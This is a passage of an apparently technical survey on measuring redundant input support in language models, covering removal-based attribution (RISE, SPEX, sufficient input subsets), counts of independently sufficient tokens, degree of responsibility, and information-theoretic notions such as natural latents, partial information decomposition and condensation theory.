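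In one example, a method based on single removals assigned 0.92 of the credit to the question, 0.08 to one of three context passages, and none to the other two or the system instruction. Removing the question disrupted the answer whatever the passages contained, while removing any one passage had little effect.

Their alternative is RISE, short for Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation. For each unit C_i, it computes the conditional mutual information

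Δ_i = I(C_i ; T | all other units)

where T is the model's prediction of the next token. This is the amount that C_i reveals about the prediction to someone who already knows the rest of the prompt. RISE then divides each Δ_i by the sum over all units, so that the scores add up to 1.

The definition is close to leave-one-out. Sengupta and colleagues prove that Δ_i is an average, over many contexts, of how far the predicted distribution with C_i differs from the one without it. RISE therefore also misses information that is repeated in the prompt. Suppose a unit has two equally likely values that determine the output, and the prompt contains it twice. The two copies together provide one bit of information, but either copy adds nothing once the other is known, so both score zero. A corollary in the paper states this result for exact duplicates.

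A score of zero is useful for finding text to cut from a prompt, since either copy could be removed, but it is misleading as an account of what supports the output. The paper illustrates its aim with three people giving directions, two of whom give the same advice, and argues that the first of those two should get the credit and the second almost none. The formula doesn't account for who spoke first, so it would give both zero. The paper also claims that adding a redundant unit leaves the original units' scores unchanged. That can't be true in general, because by the corollary, adding a copy of an original unit reduces that unit's score to zero.

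The SQuAD results are mixed:

| Method | Rank stability (higher is better) | Overlap of top five units (higher is better) | Splitting of credit among duplicates (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weights | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| RISE | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Removal | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

RISE split credit less than the removal method did but more than attention weights did, and its rankings were the least stable. The paper argues that some instability is expected because RISE moves credit away from redundant copies. Elsewhere, the paper reports RISE splitting scores of only 0.06 to 0.10 on similar prompts, which are hard to reconcile with 0.50.

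In a second test, on 30 GPT-2 examples with overlapping passages, RISE and leave-one-out had identical results, as their similar definitions would suggest. Both scored 0.0139 for splitting, against 0.8445 for attention weights. This test therefore gives no reason to prefer RISE to leave-one-out. The paper's group version is more useful for redundancy because it treats several units as one and measures their combined contribution. The two copies in the example above would together score one bit.

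### Removing groups and removing in sequence

Removing tokens as a group detects redundancy that single removals miss, provided the group contains all the tokens that can replace one another. If one of them stays in the input, the score may not change. A group that is too broad also removes unrelated evidence.

Yuan and colleagues tried to find suitable groups automatically. A model that reads both images and text wrote down the fact in the listed source, and a search found other passages that might contain it. The model then checked whether each passage established the fact by itself. Masking the source and all the accepted passages lowered survival from 76–86% to 32–38% in three models. This closed 78% of the gap between masking the source alone and masking every annotated copy. Masking random blocks of the same extra area changed survival by less than five percentage points.

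A simpler rule masked every block containing the key number or phrase. This lowered survival further, to 8–21%, but it masked three times as much of the page, and only 27% of the additional blocks were real copies.

Choosing which words to remove together is harder for a topic, since words like "chef" and "onions" are not copies of each other. An experimenter could remove all the food-related words and, in a separate run, an equal number of other words as a control. If removing the food-related words together causes a much larger drop than removing any one of them, at least two of them must matter, because a single decisive word would have caused the whole drop when removed alone. The test doesn't show how many words matter, or which of two interchangeable words the model relied on in the original run.

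Another remedy is to remove tokens in sequence without putting them back. Suppose that the cooking score falls as follows:

| Word removed next | Score | Drop at this step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| chef | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| sauce | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| soup | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| onions | 0.3 | 1.6 |

The drops now add up to 3.7 because each step starts where the previous one ended. "Onions" caused a drop of only 0.3 when it was removed first, but 1.6 when no other noun was left to compensate. The size of each drop depends heavily on the order, and under OR the last token removed would account for the entire drop. Averaging each noun's drop over all 24 possible orders gives its Shapley value.

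Removing n tokens in a fixed order takes n + 1 runs. Retesting every remaining token before each removal takes more runs (79 for the 12 removable tokens in the cooking sentence), but lets the experimenter choose the next token based on the latest results.

### Estimating interactions from samples

Measuring every interaction exactly requires testing every subset of tokens, which takes 2ⁿ runs for n tokens. The four nouns need 16 runs, 12 tokens need 4,096, and 100 tokens need more than 10³⁰. Testing only pairs takes far fewer runs but can fail in the same way as testing single tokens. If any one of three tokens is enough to keep the score unchanged, removing two still leaves the third, so every pairwise interaction measured this way is 0.

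Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid testing every subset by assuming that only a few interactions are large. They write the score as a sum over all possible groups of tokens T:

v(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| F(T)

Here S is the set of tokens kept, |S∩T| is the number of tokens in T that were kept, and F(T) is the weight of the group T. In the two-token example, the pair's weight is −1/4 under OR and +1/4 under AND, which is a quarter of the interaction in each case.

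SPEX chooses its masks so that the weights fall into a limited number of bins and add up within each bin. If few weights are large, most of them will each be the only large weight in their bin. Systematically changing the masks then flips a weight's sign depending on which tokens are in its group. An error-correcting code identifies those tokens from the pattern of flips.

Earlier methods for measuring interactions could handle only about 20 inputs, while SPEX handles around 1,000. It predicted a model's output on masked texts up to 20% better than methods that score each input separately. For a question about a photograph, it found negative interactions between parts of a dog, which Kang and colleagues interpret as redundancy.

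SPEX still needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gets equally accurate results with about a tenth as many. It runs the model on randomly masked texts, trains a set of decision trees to predict the scores, and calculates the weights from the trees. This works well when a group with a large weight contains smaller groups that also have large weights, and less well otherwise. In the paper's sentiment and image-captioning tests, more than 80% of the groups one token smaller also had large weights. A two-token OR fits this pattern, since A, B and the pair all have weights of −1/4.

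The evidence for these methods is still limited. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets. Those tests measured model outputs, although the mathematics would also work with a probe score.

Both methods also struggle when many tokens are redundant, because they keep each token only about half the time. If any one of ten tokens is enough, a random mask removes all ten in about one of every 1,024 runs, so nearly every run gives the same score. The weights are not sparse either, because each of the 1,023 groups that the ten tokens can form has a weight of −1/1,024. Butler and colleagues provide a formula that would combine these weights into a single OR term, but it requires accurate estimates of weights too small to distinguish from noise. Removing more tokens in each run would be more informative. If each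 run kept only a tenth of the tokens, all ten would be missing in about 35% of runs.

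## How can the tokens that each suffice be counted?

Removing several words together can show that they are redundant, but not how many of them independently support the representation. That number depends on what "independently support" means, and three reasonable definitions can give three different counts for the same text.

### Three counts: M, K and D

A *keep-only test* is the reverse of leave-one-out: the experimenter keeps one token or a small group, removes everything else, and checks whether the score is still at or above the threshold. A group that passes is a *sufficient subset*. (The readout token stays in every version of the text, so it doesn't count as part of the group.)

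The three counts are:

- M, the number of single tokens that pass a keep-only test.
- K, the largest number of disjoint sufficient subsets, meaning sufficient subsets that have no token in common.
- D, the size of the *smallest deletion set*, which is the fewest tokens whose joint removal pushes the score below the threshold.

M is the most literal count of tokens that each suffice. K also counts phrases and other combinations, each as one piece of evidence. D measures robustness, since the representation survives the loss of any D − 1 tokens. All three counts assume that the full text passes the threshold and that the text with every token removed fails it.

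| The representation is present if the text keeps | M | K | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| any one of five tokens | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| any two of three tokens | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| any two of five tokens | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If any one of five tokens is enough, as under OR, then M, K and D are all 5. If any two of three tokens are enough but one is not, M is 0. K is 1 because two separate pairs would need four tokens, and D is 2 because removing one token still leaves a pair. Under the same rule with five tokens, K is 2, and D is 4 because a pair remains until four tokens are removed. In general, if any m of n tokens are enough but fewer are not, K is n/m rounded down and D is n − m + 1.

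Leave-one-out tests show no failures in any of these cases, because removing a single token can make the representation fail only when D is 1. In the two cases where M is 0, single-token keep-only tests show no successes either. An experimenter who ran both tests there would find no token necessary or sufficient on its own, and might wrongly conclude that the tokens were irrelevant.

The counts also depend on the threshold. In the earlier example of four words that each add 1.0 to the score, M, K and D are all 4 with a threshold of 1.0. With a threshold of 2.0 they are 0, 2 and 3, and with 3.5 they are 0, 1 and 1. Applying the logistic function to both the score and the threshold doesn't change the counts, because the same texts still pass. The counts therefore avoid the saturation that made single drops look tiny.

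### Why K is at most D

M can't exceed K, since single tokens that each suffice are disjoint sufficient subsets. K can't exceed D as long as adding tokens to a sufficient subset never pushes the score below the threshold.

1. Take K disjoint sufficient subsets and any deletion set X.
2. Suppose X contains no token from one of those subsets, S. Then all of S is still in the text after the experimenter removes X.
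3. S is enough by itself, and by the condition the other remaining tokens can't undo that. The representation survives, which contradicts the choice of X as a deletion set.
4. So X contains at least one token from every subset. The subsets share no tokens, so X has at least K tokens.

This also applies to the smallest deletion set, so K ≤ D. The two can differ because sufficient subsets overlap. If any two of five tokens suffice, a deletion set has to remove at least one token from each of the ten possible pairs, whereas K counts only pairs that don't share a token.

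A *hitting set* contains at least one element from each of several other sets. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) sets out a more general result from research on formal explanations of classifiers. The minimal groups of inputs that can change a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal groups that guarantee it, and vice versa. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) traces this result to earlier work on diagnosing faulty systems. The AND case (M = 0, K = 1, D = 1) matches a small example in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), where features 2 and 3 together guarantee the decision and changing either one can overturn it.

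An experimenter with a list of all the minimal sufficient subsets could therefore calculate D without any more model runs. Finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every problem, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can do it in practice. With a language model, making the list is usually the bigger obstacle, because each candidate subset needs its own run.

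In this formal work, a group is sufficient only if the decision stays the same for every possible value of the other inputs. Fixing one more input can only narrow the possibilities, so the condition in the proof holds automatically. A token-removal experiment tries just one replacement for the missing tokens, such as a mask, and a transformer need not obey the condition. Take this invented sentence:

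> The film was funny, moving and never dull.

Suppose a probe for praise has a threshold of 2.0 and its score starts at zero. "Funny" and "moving" each add 2.0, "dull" on its own subtracts 3.0, and the phrase "never dull" adds 1.0. A sentence containing "funny", "moving" and "never dull" scores 5.0. "Funny" and "moving" are each enough to reach the threshold, so K is 2. But removing just "never" lowers the score to 1.0, which is below the threshold, so D is only 1.

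With a handful of tokens, the experimenter can check the condition by testing every subset. With more tokens, the experimenter can start with none, add them back in a random order, and watch for a score that passes the threshold and later drops below it. One such drop disproves the condition, but finding none in many random orders doesn't prove it. Another check takes less compute because the proof only uses texts that contain one of the K chosen subsets. The experimenter can add random selections of the other tokens to each of these subsets and see whether the representation survives.

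### Finding disjoint sufficient subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, introduced an algorithm that collects *sufficient input subsets* from a single input. It works with any model whose decision amounts to a score passing a threshold. The collection should meet three criteria:

1. Each subset passes the threshold when everything outside it is masked.
2. No smaller group within a subset passes.
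3. After all the subsets in the collection are masked, what remains fails.

Checking every possible subset would take too long, so the algorithm uses *backward selection*. It masks the token whose masking lowers the score least, tests all the remaining tokens again, and repeats until it has masked the whole text. Then it restores tokens, starting with the last one it masked, until the score passes the threshold. The restored tokens are the first subset. The algorithm masks them permanently and searches the rest of the text for another subset, stopping when the remaining tokens together no longer pass the threshold.

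In the cooking sentence, suppose that the experimenter tests only the four nouns and leaves the other words in place. If backward selection masks "chef", "sauce", "soup" and "onions" in that order, the scores are 3.8, 3.3, 1.9 and 0.3, as in the sequential removals above. "Onions" alone scores 1.9, just under the threshold of 2.0. Restoring "soup" raises the score to 3.3, so "onions" and "soup" are the first subset. Now suppose that "chef" and "sauce" score 2.2 together and 1.4 and 1.2 separately. They form a second subset. The score without any of the nouns is 0.3, so the search ends.

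No noun passes alone, so M is 0. "Soup" scores at most 1.9 by itself, because otherwise backward selection would have kept it instead of "onions". Four nouns can form at most two pairs that don't share a noun, so K is 2. Removing all four nouns makes the representation fail, so D is at most 4. If the other four pairs also pass, D is 3.

The algorithm keeps masking after the score first falls below the threshold, because the score may recover. In an example from Carter and colleagues, an image classifier's predicted probability for a handwritten 9 dropped below the threshold of 0.7, then rose above it again as the algorithm masked more pixels. The final subset, with a probability of 0.704, was much smaller than the one an early stop would have produced. It also lay inside a larger set of pixels that had scored below the threshold, which violates the condition behind K ≤ D.

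In their main experiment on text, they trained an LSTM, a network that reads words one after another, to predict from a beer review how the reviewer rated the beer's aroma on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted predictions of at least 0.85 as strongly positive and at most 0.45 as strongly negative. To mask a word, they replaced its vector with the average vector over the whole vocabulary. This changed the predictions less than deleting the word or replacing it with a padding token or a vector of zeros.

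The median subset found by backward selection contained 3.9% of a review's words. Three other methods ranked the words and restored the highest-ranked ones until the score passed the threshold. The median was 5.1% when words were ranked by single removals, 7.2% with LIME and 7.7% with integrated gradients, the last two being popular attribution methods. Single removals did worse than backward selection because they don't measure a word's importance after other words have been removed.

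Most reviews yielded only one or two subsets, so by this count the LSTM's predictions had little redundant support. Some subsets for negative aroma were single words, such as "vomit" and "awful". One for positive aroma consisted of "grapefruit", "mango" and "pineapple". The counts depend on the model as well as the text. When Carter and colleagues gave the LSTM's subsets to a convolutional network that predicted the ratings about equally well, most did not produce the same decision.

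The number of subsets found is only a lower bound on K. Suppose four words w, x, y and z add 1, 2, 2 and 1 to the score, and the threshold is 3. Greedy backward selection masks the two weak words first and leaves x and y, which score 4. The remaining words, w and z, score only 2, so the search stops after finding one subset. But pairing each strong word with a weak one gives two subsets that each score 3, w with x and y with z, so K is 2.

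The result with x and y meets all three criteria, because none of them requires the largest possible collection. Carter and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds every subset when the score is the maximum over groups of inputs that don't overlap. In other cases, the experimenter can repeat the search with some random choices and keep the largest collection. Any set of disjoint subsets that each pass gives a lower bound, however the experimenter found it. The total number of tokens in a finished collection is an upper bound on D, because removing all of them makes the representation fail.

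The first pass of the search takes about n²/2 model runs for n tokens, or about 125,000 for 500 tokens. For long texts, it therefore makes more sense to search over sentences first, then over the tokens within the important ones.

Carter and colleagues applied the algorithm only to model outputs, but the score can be any function of the text, including a probe's output at a fixed readout position. An SAE feature needs one adjustment because once its activation reaches zero, every further removal ties, and backward selection has no basis for choosing among them. The experimenter can rank removals by the feature's value before the cutoff is applied and still use the activation to decide whether a subset passes. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (Chowdhury and Manocha, 2026) uses a similar method to remove steps from a model's written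 reasoning. A continuous measure, such as the model's confidence, determines which step to try next, and a deletion is allowed only if the answer stays the same.

### Degree of responsibility

M, K and D describe a whole text. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, provide a number for each individual cause, which they call its *degree of responsibility*. Applied to tokens, it is

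responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

where k is the fewest other tokens that must go before this one becomes decisive. A token that never becomes decisive gets 0.

Their opening example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so k is 0 and the responsibility is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before a given supporter's vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

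The three cases from the start of this section work out as follows:

| The representation needs | Other tokens that must go first | Responsibility of each | Shapley value of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| any one of five tokens | 4 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| any two of three tokens | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| any two of five tokens | 3 | 1/4 | 1/5 |

The Shapley value is the same whether any one of five tokens suffices or any two of the five together suffice, because in both cases five interchangeable tokens split one point of credit equally. Responsibility differs between the two cases, but responsibilities are not shares of the credit, because they need not add up to 1. When any two of three tokens together suffice, for example, the responsibilities add up to 1.5.

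In these cases, responsibility is 1/D because the tokens are interchangeable. It is more informative when they are not. Suppose an astronomy representation requires "astronomer" and at least one of "galaxy" and "nebula". Removing "astronomer" alone eliminates the representation, so its responsibility is 1. Removing "galaxy" eliminates it only if "nebula" has already been removed, and vice versa, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. If adding tokens never eliminates a representation that had survived, the highest responsibility in a text is always 1/D.

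Computing exact responsibility requires a search over many subsets, but a single sequence of removals gives a lower bound for one token. In the cooking sequence, the score crossed the threshold when "soup" was removed, after "chef" and "sauce". "Soup" therefore needs at most two other removals to become decisive, so its responsibility is at least 1/3.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain events, describes responsibility as a "degree of necessity". It reports an experiment in which Chockler and Halpern's definition predicted people's judgements about members of a group better than a simple counterfactual test did. This supports the definition as an account of ordinary judgements, but it isn't evidence about what happens inside a language model.

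Another of Chockler and Halpern's examples shows a limit of removal experiments. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. If the analysis includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, each throw has a responsibility of 1/2. If it also includes which rock hit the bottle, Billy's throw has a responsibility of 0. A removal experiment records only which tokens were present and whether the representation survived, so "galaxy" and "nebula" would both get 1/2 even if the model had relied only on "galaxy" in the original run.

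### Sufficient subsets that make no sense to a reader

A sufficient subset can be very different from the evidence that a person would point to. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) showed this with *input reduction*, a method that repeatedly removes the least important word for as long as the model's prediction stays the same. One model received a passage about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction shortened the question to "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

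Feng and colleagues reduced questions about passages, questions about images, and sentences that a model had to compare with another sentence. The reduced inputs averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 words. When people answered the reduced questions instead of the full ones, their score on questions about passages fell from about 81 to 32 out of 100, and their accuracy on questions about images fell from 76% to 41%. People showed little consistent preference between reduced inputs and inputs with words removed at random.

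Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since ordinary training doesn't teach a model to be unsure about fragments. They tested this by training the models further to give uncertain predictions on reduced inputs. Accuracy on normal inputs barely changed, but the average reduced question about a passage grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. The size of a sufficient subset therefore depends partly on how a model handles strange inputs. In the Tesla example, the passage stayed in place, so the model might have given the same answer with no question at all. In that case, "did" would not be evidence for the answer. The experimenter should check whether the text fails the threshold when every tested token is removed.

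Later studies have found that language models also tolerate heavy cuts to their input. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, pruned ordinary Wikipedia text one token at a time and required the model to produce exactly the same continuation. They shortened more than 99.5% of the prompts, removing an average of 23.8 out of 39.3 tokens. The last token was the hardest to remove.

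*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts containing worked examples while preserving the content of the output. For two models with about 70 billion parameters, 86% and 79% of the characters could be removed, compared with 52% for an 8-billion-parameter model. The paper attributes the difference mainly to size, but size can't be the whole explanation, because only 44% could be removed for a 24-billion-parameter model. In Chowdhury and Manocha's experiments, an average of 46% of reasoning steps could be removed.

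These percentages don't measure input redundancy, because pruning stops after finding one sufficient subset. In the sentence about the student who read about galaxies, an experimenter could remove nearly everything except "galaxies" and keep the astronomy representation, yet K would be 1. To measure redundancy, the experimenter would also have to mask the sufficient subset and test whether the text that pruning removed is sufficient by itself, as Carter and colleagues do.

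Greedy pruning may not find the smallest subset. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) removes tokens from written reasoning and re-scores the rest after each removal, but describes this as a myopic approximation that isn't guaranteed to be optimal.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?*, applied sufficient input subsets to GPT, BERT and XLNet on tasks such as finding code that matches a description. They report that the models performed well on fragments that were meaningless to people, and that BERT kept more than 90% of its performance with 80% of the input masked. However, they trained models on the masked inputs and the subsets, so the results partly reflect what a model can learn from fragments, rather than whether fragments are enough for a model trained on full texts.

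The same problem could inflate M and K for a probe. The cooking probe's threshold of 2.0 came from complete texts on other subjects, and a lone word surrounded by masks might score above it for reasons unrelated to cooking. To check for this, the experimenter can run the keep-only test on fragments of non-cooking texts, keeping the same number of tokens and using the same kind of mask. If 20% of those fragments pass, a passing token in a cooking text is weak evidence, and the experimenter should raise the threshold until nearly all the non-cooking fragments fail.

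## How does redundancy in one text relate to redundancy across many texts?

The counts M, K and D describe how one model handles one text. Information theory defines redundancy for a distribution of texts (a set of possible texts with a probability for each) and involves no language model. The two approaches can give different results. In a collection of only recipes, the word "onions" adds no information about the topic, because every text is about cooking. But removing "onions" from one recipe could still push a cooking probe below its threshold.

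### Entropy and mutual information

*Entropy* measures uncertainty about a quantity that varies. *Condensation*, an introduction to a theory of concepts, explains that an outcome with probability p provides log₂(1/p) bits of information. The entropy H is the average of this information over all outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely words has 2 bits.

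The conditional entropy H(Λ | X) is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains for someone who knows X. *Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty:

I(Λ ; X) = H(Λ) − H(Λ | X)

It is zero if X reveals nothing about Λ, and equals H(Λ) if X determines Λ completely.

In an informal experiment in April 2026, a researcher used texts of three words each. A coin toss picks the topic, animals or tools, and each word is then a random choice between two words on that topic, "cat" or "dog" for animals and "hammer" or "saw" for tools. One text might be "cat dog cat" and another "saw hammer saw". The topic has an entropy of 1 bit and each word has 2 bits. Any one word reveals the topic, so the mutual information between the topic and each word is 1 bit. The entropies of the three words add up to 6 bits, but a whole text has only 4: one for the topic and one for each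 of the three word choices.

### Natural latents

A *latent variable* is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that helps to explain what they do observe. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about the world but may use different latent variables to do so. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, so that translation between them is possible. The answer involves two conditions on a latent variable Λ and the observed parts X_1, …, X_n:

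- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, the parts are independent of each other.
- Redundancy: each part determines Λ on its own, so H(Λ | X_i) = 0 for every i. In the approximate version, H(Λ | X_i) is at most some small ε.

A latent variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The topic of the three-word texts is an example. Once a reader knows that the topic is animals, the first word doesn't help predict whether the second is "cat" or "dog". Any one of the words is also enough to reveal the topic. Wentworth and Lorell's physical example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, which can be estimated from a single chunk of the gas.

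Suppose Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation. Bob's latent must then contain any information that two parts share. Each part determines Alice's latent, so the parts share that information, and Bob's latent must also determine Alice's. For the converse, suppose there are two parts and Bob uses X_1 as his latent. This satisfies mediation trivially, because nothing about X_1 remains uncertain once it is known. For Alice's guarantee to cover this choice, X_1 alone must determine her latent. The same holds for X_2, which gives the redundancy condition.

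Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems that must cope with losing individual inputs will often track natural latents. That would be a reason to expect input redundancy in language models, but they offer the claim as an intuition and don't prove it.

They also calculate how closely the redundancy condition holds in one example. Someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then flips it another 1,000 times. If all biases are equally likely at the start, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether heads or tails was more common in the first batch. Seeing the second batch reduces this to an average of 0.058 bits, which comes mainly from coins that are close to fair.

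### Any one part, or all but one

*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* distinguishes two versions of the redundancy condition. Under *strong redundancy*, any single part gives roughly the same information about the latent as all the parts together. For example, a thermometer in any part of a bucket of water at equilibrium gives the temperature of the whole bucket. Under *weak redundancy*, all the parts but one give roughly the same information as all of them. For example, 999 rolls of a biased die reveal its bias about as well as 1,000 rolls do, although a single roll reveals very little.

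The difference can be large. In a numerical test from the same work, the latent is a number drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the parts are 24 measurements of it, each with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance of the latent is 1 before any measurement, 1/5 after one, 1/93 after 23 and 1/97 after all 24. For normal distributions, the information lost is half the logarithm of the ratio of the variances:

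- keeping all but one measurement: ½ log₂(97/93) ≈ 0.03 bits lost
- keeping only one measurement: ½ log₂(97/5) ≈ 2.14 bits lost

All 24 measurements together provide 3.30 bits. Dropping one therefore costs about 1% of the information, while keeping only one costs about 65%.

A keep-only test on every token corresponds to strong redundancy, and a leave-one-out test corresponds to weak redundancy. For a single text, strong redundancy means that M equals the number of tokens, and weak redundancy means that D is at least 2. With two or more parts, strong redundancy implies weak redundancy, because seeing more parts can't increase a reader's average uncertainty. This isn't guaranteed for a transformer, as the "never dull" example showed.

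The correspondence is also loose because entropy is an average over texts. If H(Λ | X_i) is 0.05 bits, the word in position i might leave a little uncertainty about Λ in every text, or it might determine Λ in 95% of texts and leave one bit of uncertainty in the other 5%. A removal experiment on one text can't distinguish these cases, so the experimenter would have to repeat it on a sample of texts.

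Grouping the parts can turn weak redundancy into strong redundancy. A single roll gives little information about a die's bias, but the first 500 rolls and the last 500 each give a good estimate. Similarly, if no single word of an article is enough for a representation to survive, each half might be, and the experimenter can check by running the keep-only test on each.

### Two shares of a secret

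The conditions differ most in *secret sharing*, a technique from cryptography. In a two-of-three scheme, three people each hold a share of a secret. Any two of them can combine their shares to recover it, but one share alone reveals nothing.

Here is a small version. The secret T is 0, 1 or 2, with equal probability, and r is a random number from the same range. All sums wrap around after 2, so that 3 becomes 0 and 4 becomes 1. The shares are

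A = r, B = T + r, C = T + 2r

If T is 1 and r is 2, the shares are A = 2, B = 0 and C = 2. The holders of A and B recover the secret as B − A, which is −2, or 1 after wrapping around. The holders of A and C can use C − 2A, and the holders of B and C can use 2B − C. But someone who sees only that B is 0 can't rule out any value of T, because each value of T fits exactly one value of r.

The uncertainty about T starts at log₂3, or 1.58 bits, stays there after one share, and falls to zero after two. Weak redundancy therefore holds perfectly, and strong redundancy fails as badly as it can. A model that decoded this secret from three tokens would match the earlier case where any two of three tokens suffice (M = 0, K = 1 and D = 2). Ordinary words are rarely this uninformative on their own, since a reader can usually infer something about the topic from a word such as "nebula", even when the word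 doesn't settle it.

*Partial information decomposition*, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, is a way to separate such cases. For two words X_1 and X_2 and a target T, it divides the information into four amounts. R is redundant information, which either word provides. U_1 and U_2 are unique to one word. S is synergistic information, which only the two words together provide. These amounts have to satisfy

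I(T ; X_1) = R + U_1

I(T ; X_2) = R + U_2

I(T ; X_1 and X_2) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S

With two words from the three-word texts, and the topic as the target, each of the three quantities on the left is 1 bit. The only solution without negative amounts is R = 1 and everything else zero. With shares A and B, the first two quantities are zero and the third is 1.58 bits, so all the information is synergistic.

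Subtracting the first two equations from the third gives S − R. Like the interaction between two tokens, this is negative for redundancy and positive for synergy, and equal amounts of the two cancel out. The decomposition is meant to separate them, but its three equations have four unknowns, so it needs an additional rule.

Suppose one word reveals whether a text is about astronomy, another reveals whether it is in the past tense, and the target is both facts together. The facts are independent, and each carries 1 bit. Intuitively, R = 0 and each word provides 1 bit of unique information. But the equations also allow R = 1 and S = 1 with no unique information, which is the result Williams and Beer's rule gives. For each outcome, the rule compares how much information each word provides about it and takes the smaller amount, even if the words provide different information. Later researchers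 have proposed other rules, but there is no consensus on which is right.

### Scope in condensation theory

Even if a representation clearly concerns the topic of a text, we can still ask which tokens the topic is about. Sam Eisenstat's *condensation theory* defines a concept as a piece of information together with its *scope*, the set of tokens it is about. In the three-word texts, the topic has scope {1, 2, 3}, and the choice between "cat" and "dog" in the second word has scope {2}.

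*Condensation* explains the theory with an information desk. Clerks answer questions from notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and a clerk then fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to keep the total amount of text fetched as small as possible. Information that several answers share should therefore go into one notebook with several tags, so that clerks never fetch it twice.

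For the three-word texts, the questions are which word is in each position, and the notebooks tagged with a position must together determine the word there. The table compares three ways to file the information by the number of bits each uses.

| Question | Minimum cost | Each word filed separately | Topic filed under all three words | Topic filed under words 2 and 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
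| any one word | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| words 1 and 2, or 1 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| all three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The least information a clerk must fetch to recover a set of words is the joint entropy of those words. Filing the topic under all three words achieves this minimum for every set. If the topic is filed under only words 2 and 3, the notebook for word 1 has to contain the whole word, including its topic, so a clerk who needs words 1 and 2 fetches the topic twice.

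A condensation is *perfect* if every question has the minimum cost. Any single token in a concept's scope then determines the concept, which is strong redundancy again. Eisenstat proved that two nearly perfect condensations of the same data contain approximately the same concepts.

Perfect condensation isn't always possible. In secret sharing, for example, any two of the three shares are independent, so they have no information in common to put in a shared notebook. If the shares are stored separately, answering a question about all three takes 4.75 bits, although their joint entropy is only 3.17 bits.

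*Research directions in condensation* describes a looser condition, in which a concept only has to be recoverable from enough of the observations in its scope. Counting observations may be the wrong way to measure "enough". If the concept is the shape of a coloured region, many points close together reveal less about it than the same number spread out. Similarly, ten words from one sentence might reveal less about an article's topic than ten words from different paragraphs.

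The theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed. *Condensation* also describes its retrieval rule as artificial and hard to justify except by the results it leads to.

### Scoring features from real models

In the April 2026 experiment, the researcher trained a small four-layer transformer on the three-word texts. A linear probe recovered the topic from its activations every time. The probe doesn't determine a feature's scope, so the researcher used mutual information to define it as the set of positions whose tokens correlate with the feature. This gave a scope of {1, 2, 3} and the minimum cost for every question.

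The next tests used larger sets of 50,000 short texts and read the model's activations at the last token. The researcher broke the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and with random directions as a control. Each feature became a yes-or-no concept, on for some top percentage of texts. After assigning scopes by mutual information, the researcher kept the most informative features and calculated how many bits they saved compared with filing each token separately.

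One dataset was built from seven known yes-or-no concepts, and each text consisted of eight vectors in place of words. One concept covered all eight positions, two covered half of them each, and four covered neighbouring pairs. Each concept was true 15% of the time. The sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the saving that the true concepts and the positions they covered would have given, while PCA and random directions did much worse. The autoencoder did best when its features were on for 15% of texts, although nothing in the procedure specified that rate.

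The second dataset contained the first eight words of children's stories, which the researcher ran through a small transformer and GPT-2 small. The sparse autoencoder again did best and random directions worst, but by smaller margins. The autoencoder's top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a", and the top PCA feature responded to whether the last word was a function word. "Once upon" alone might be enough to activate the story feature, but only an experiment that removes the other words could confirm this.

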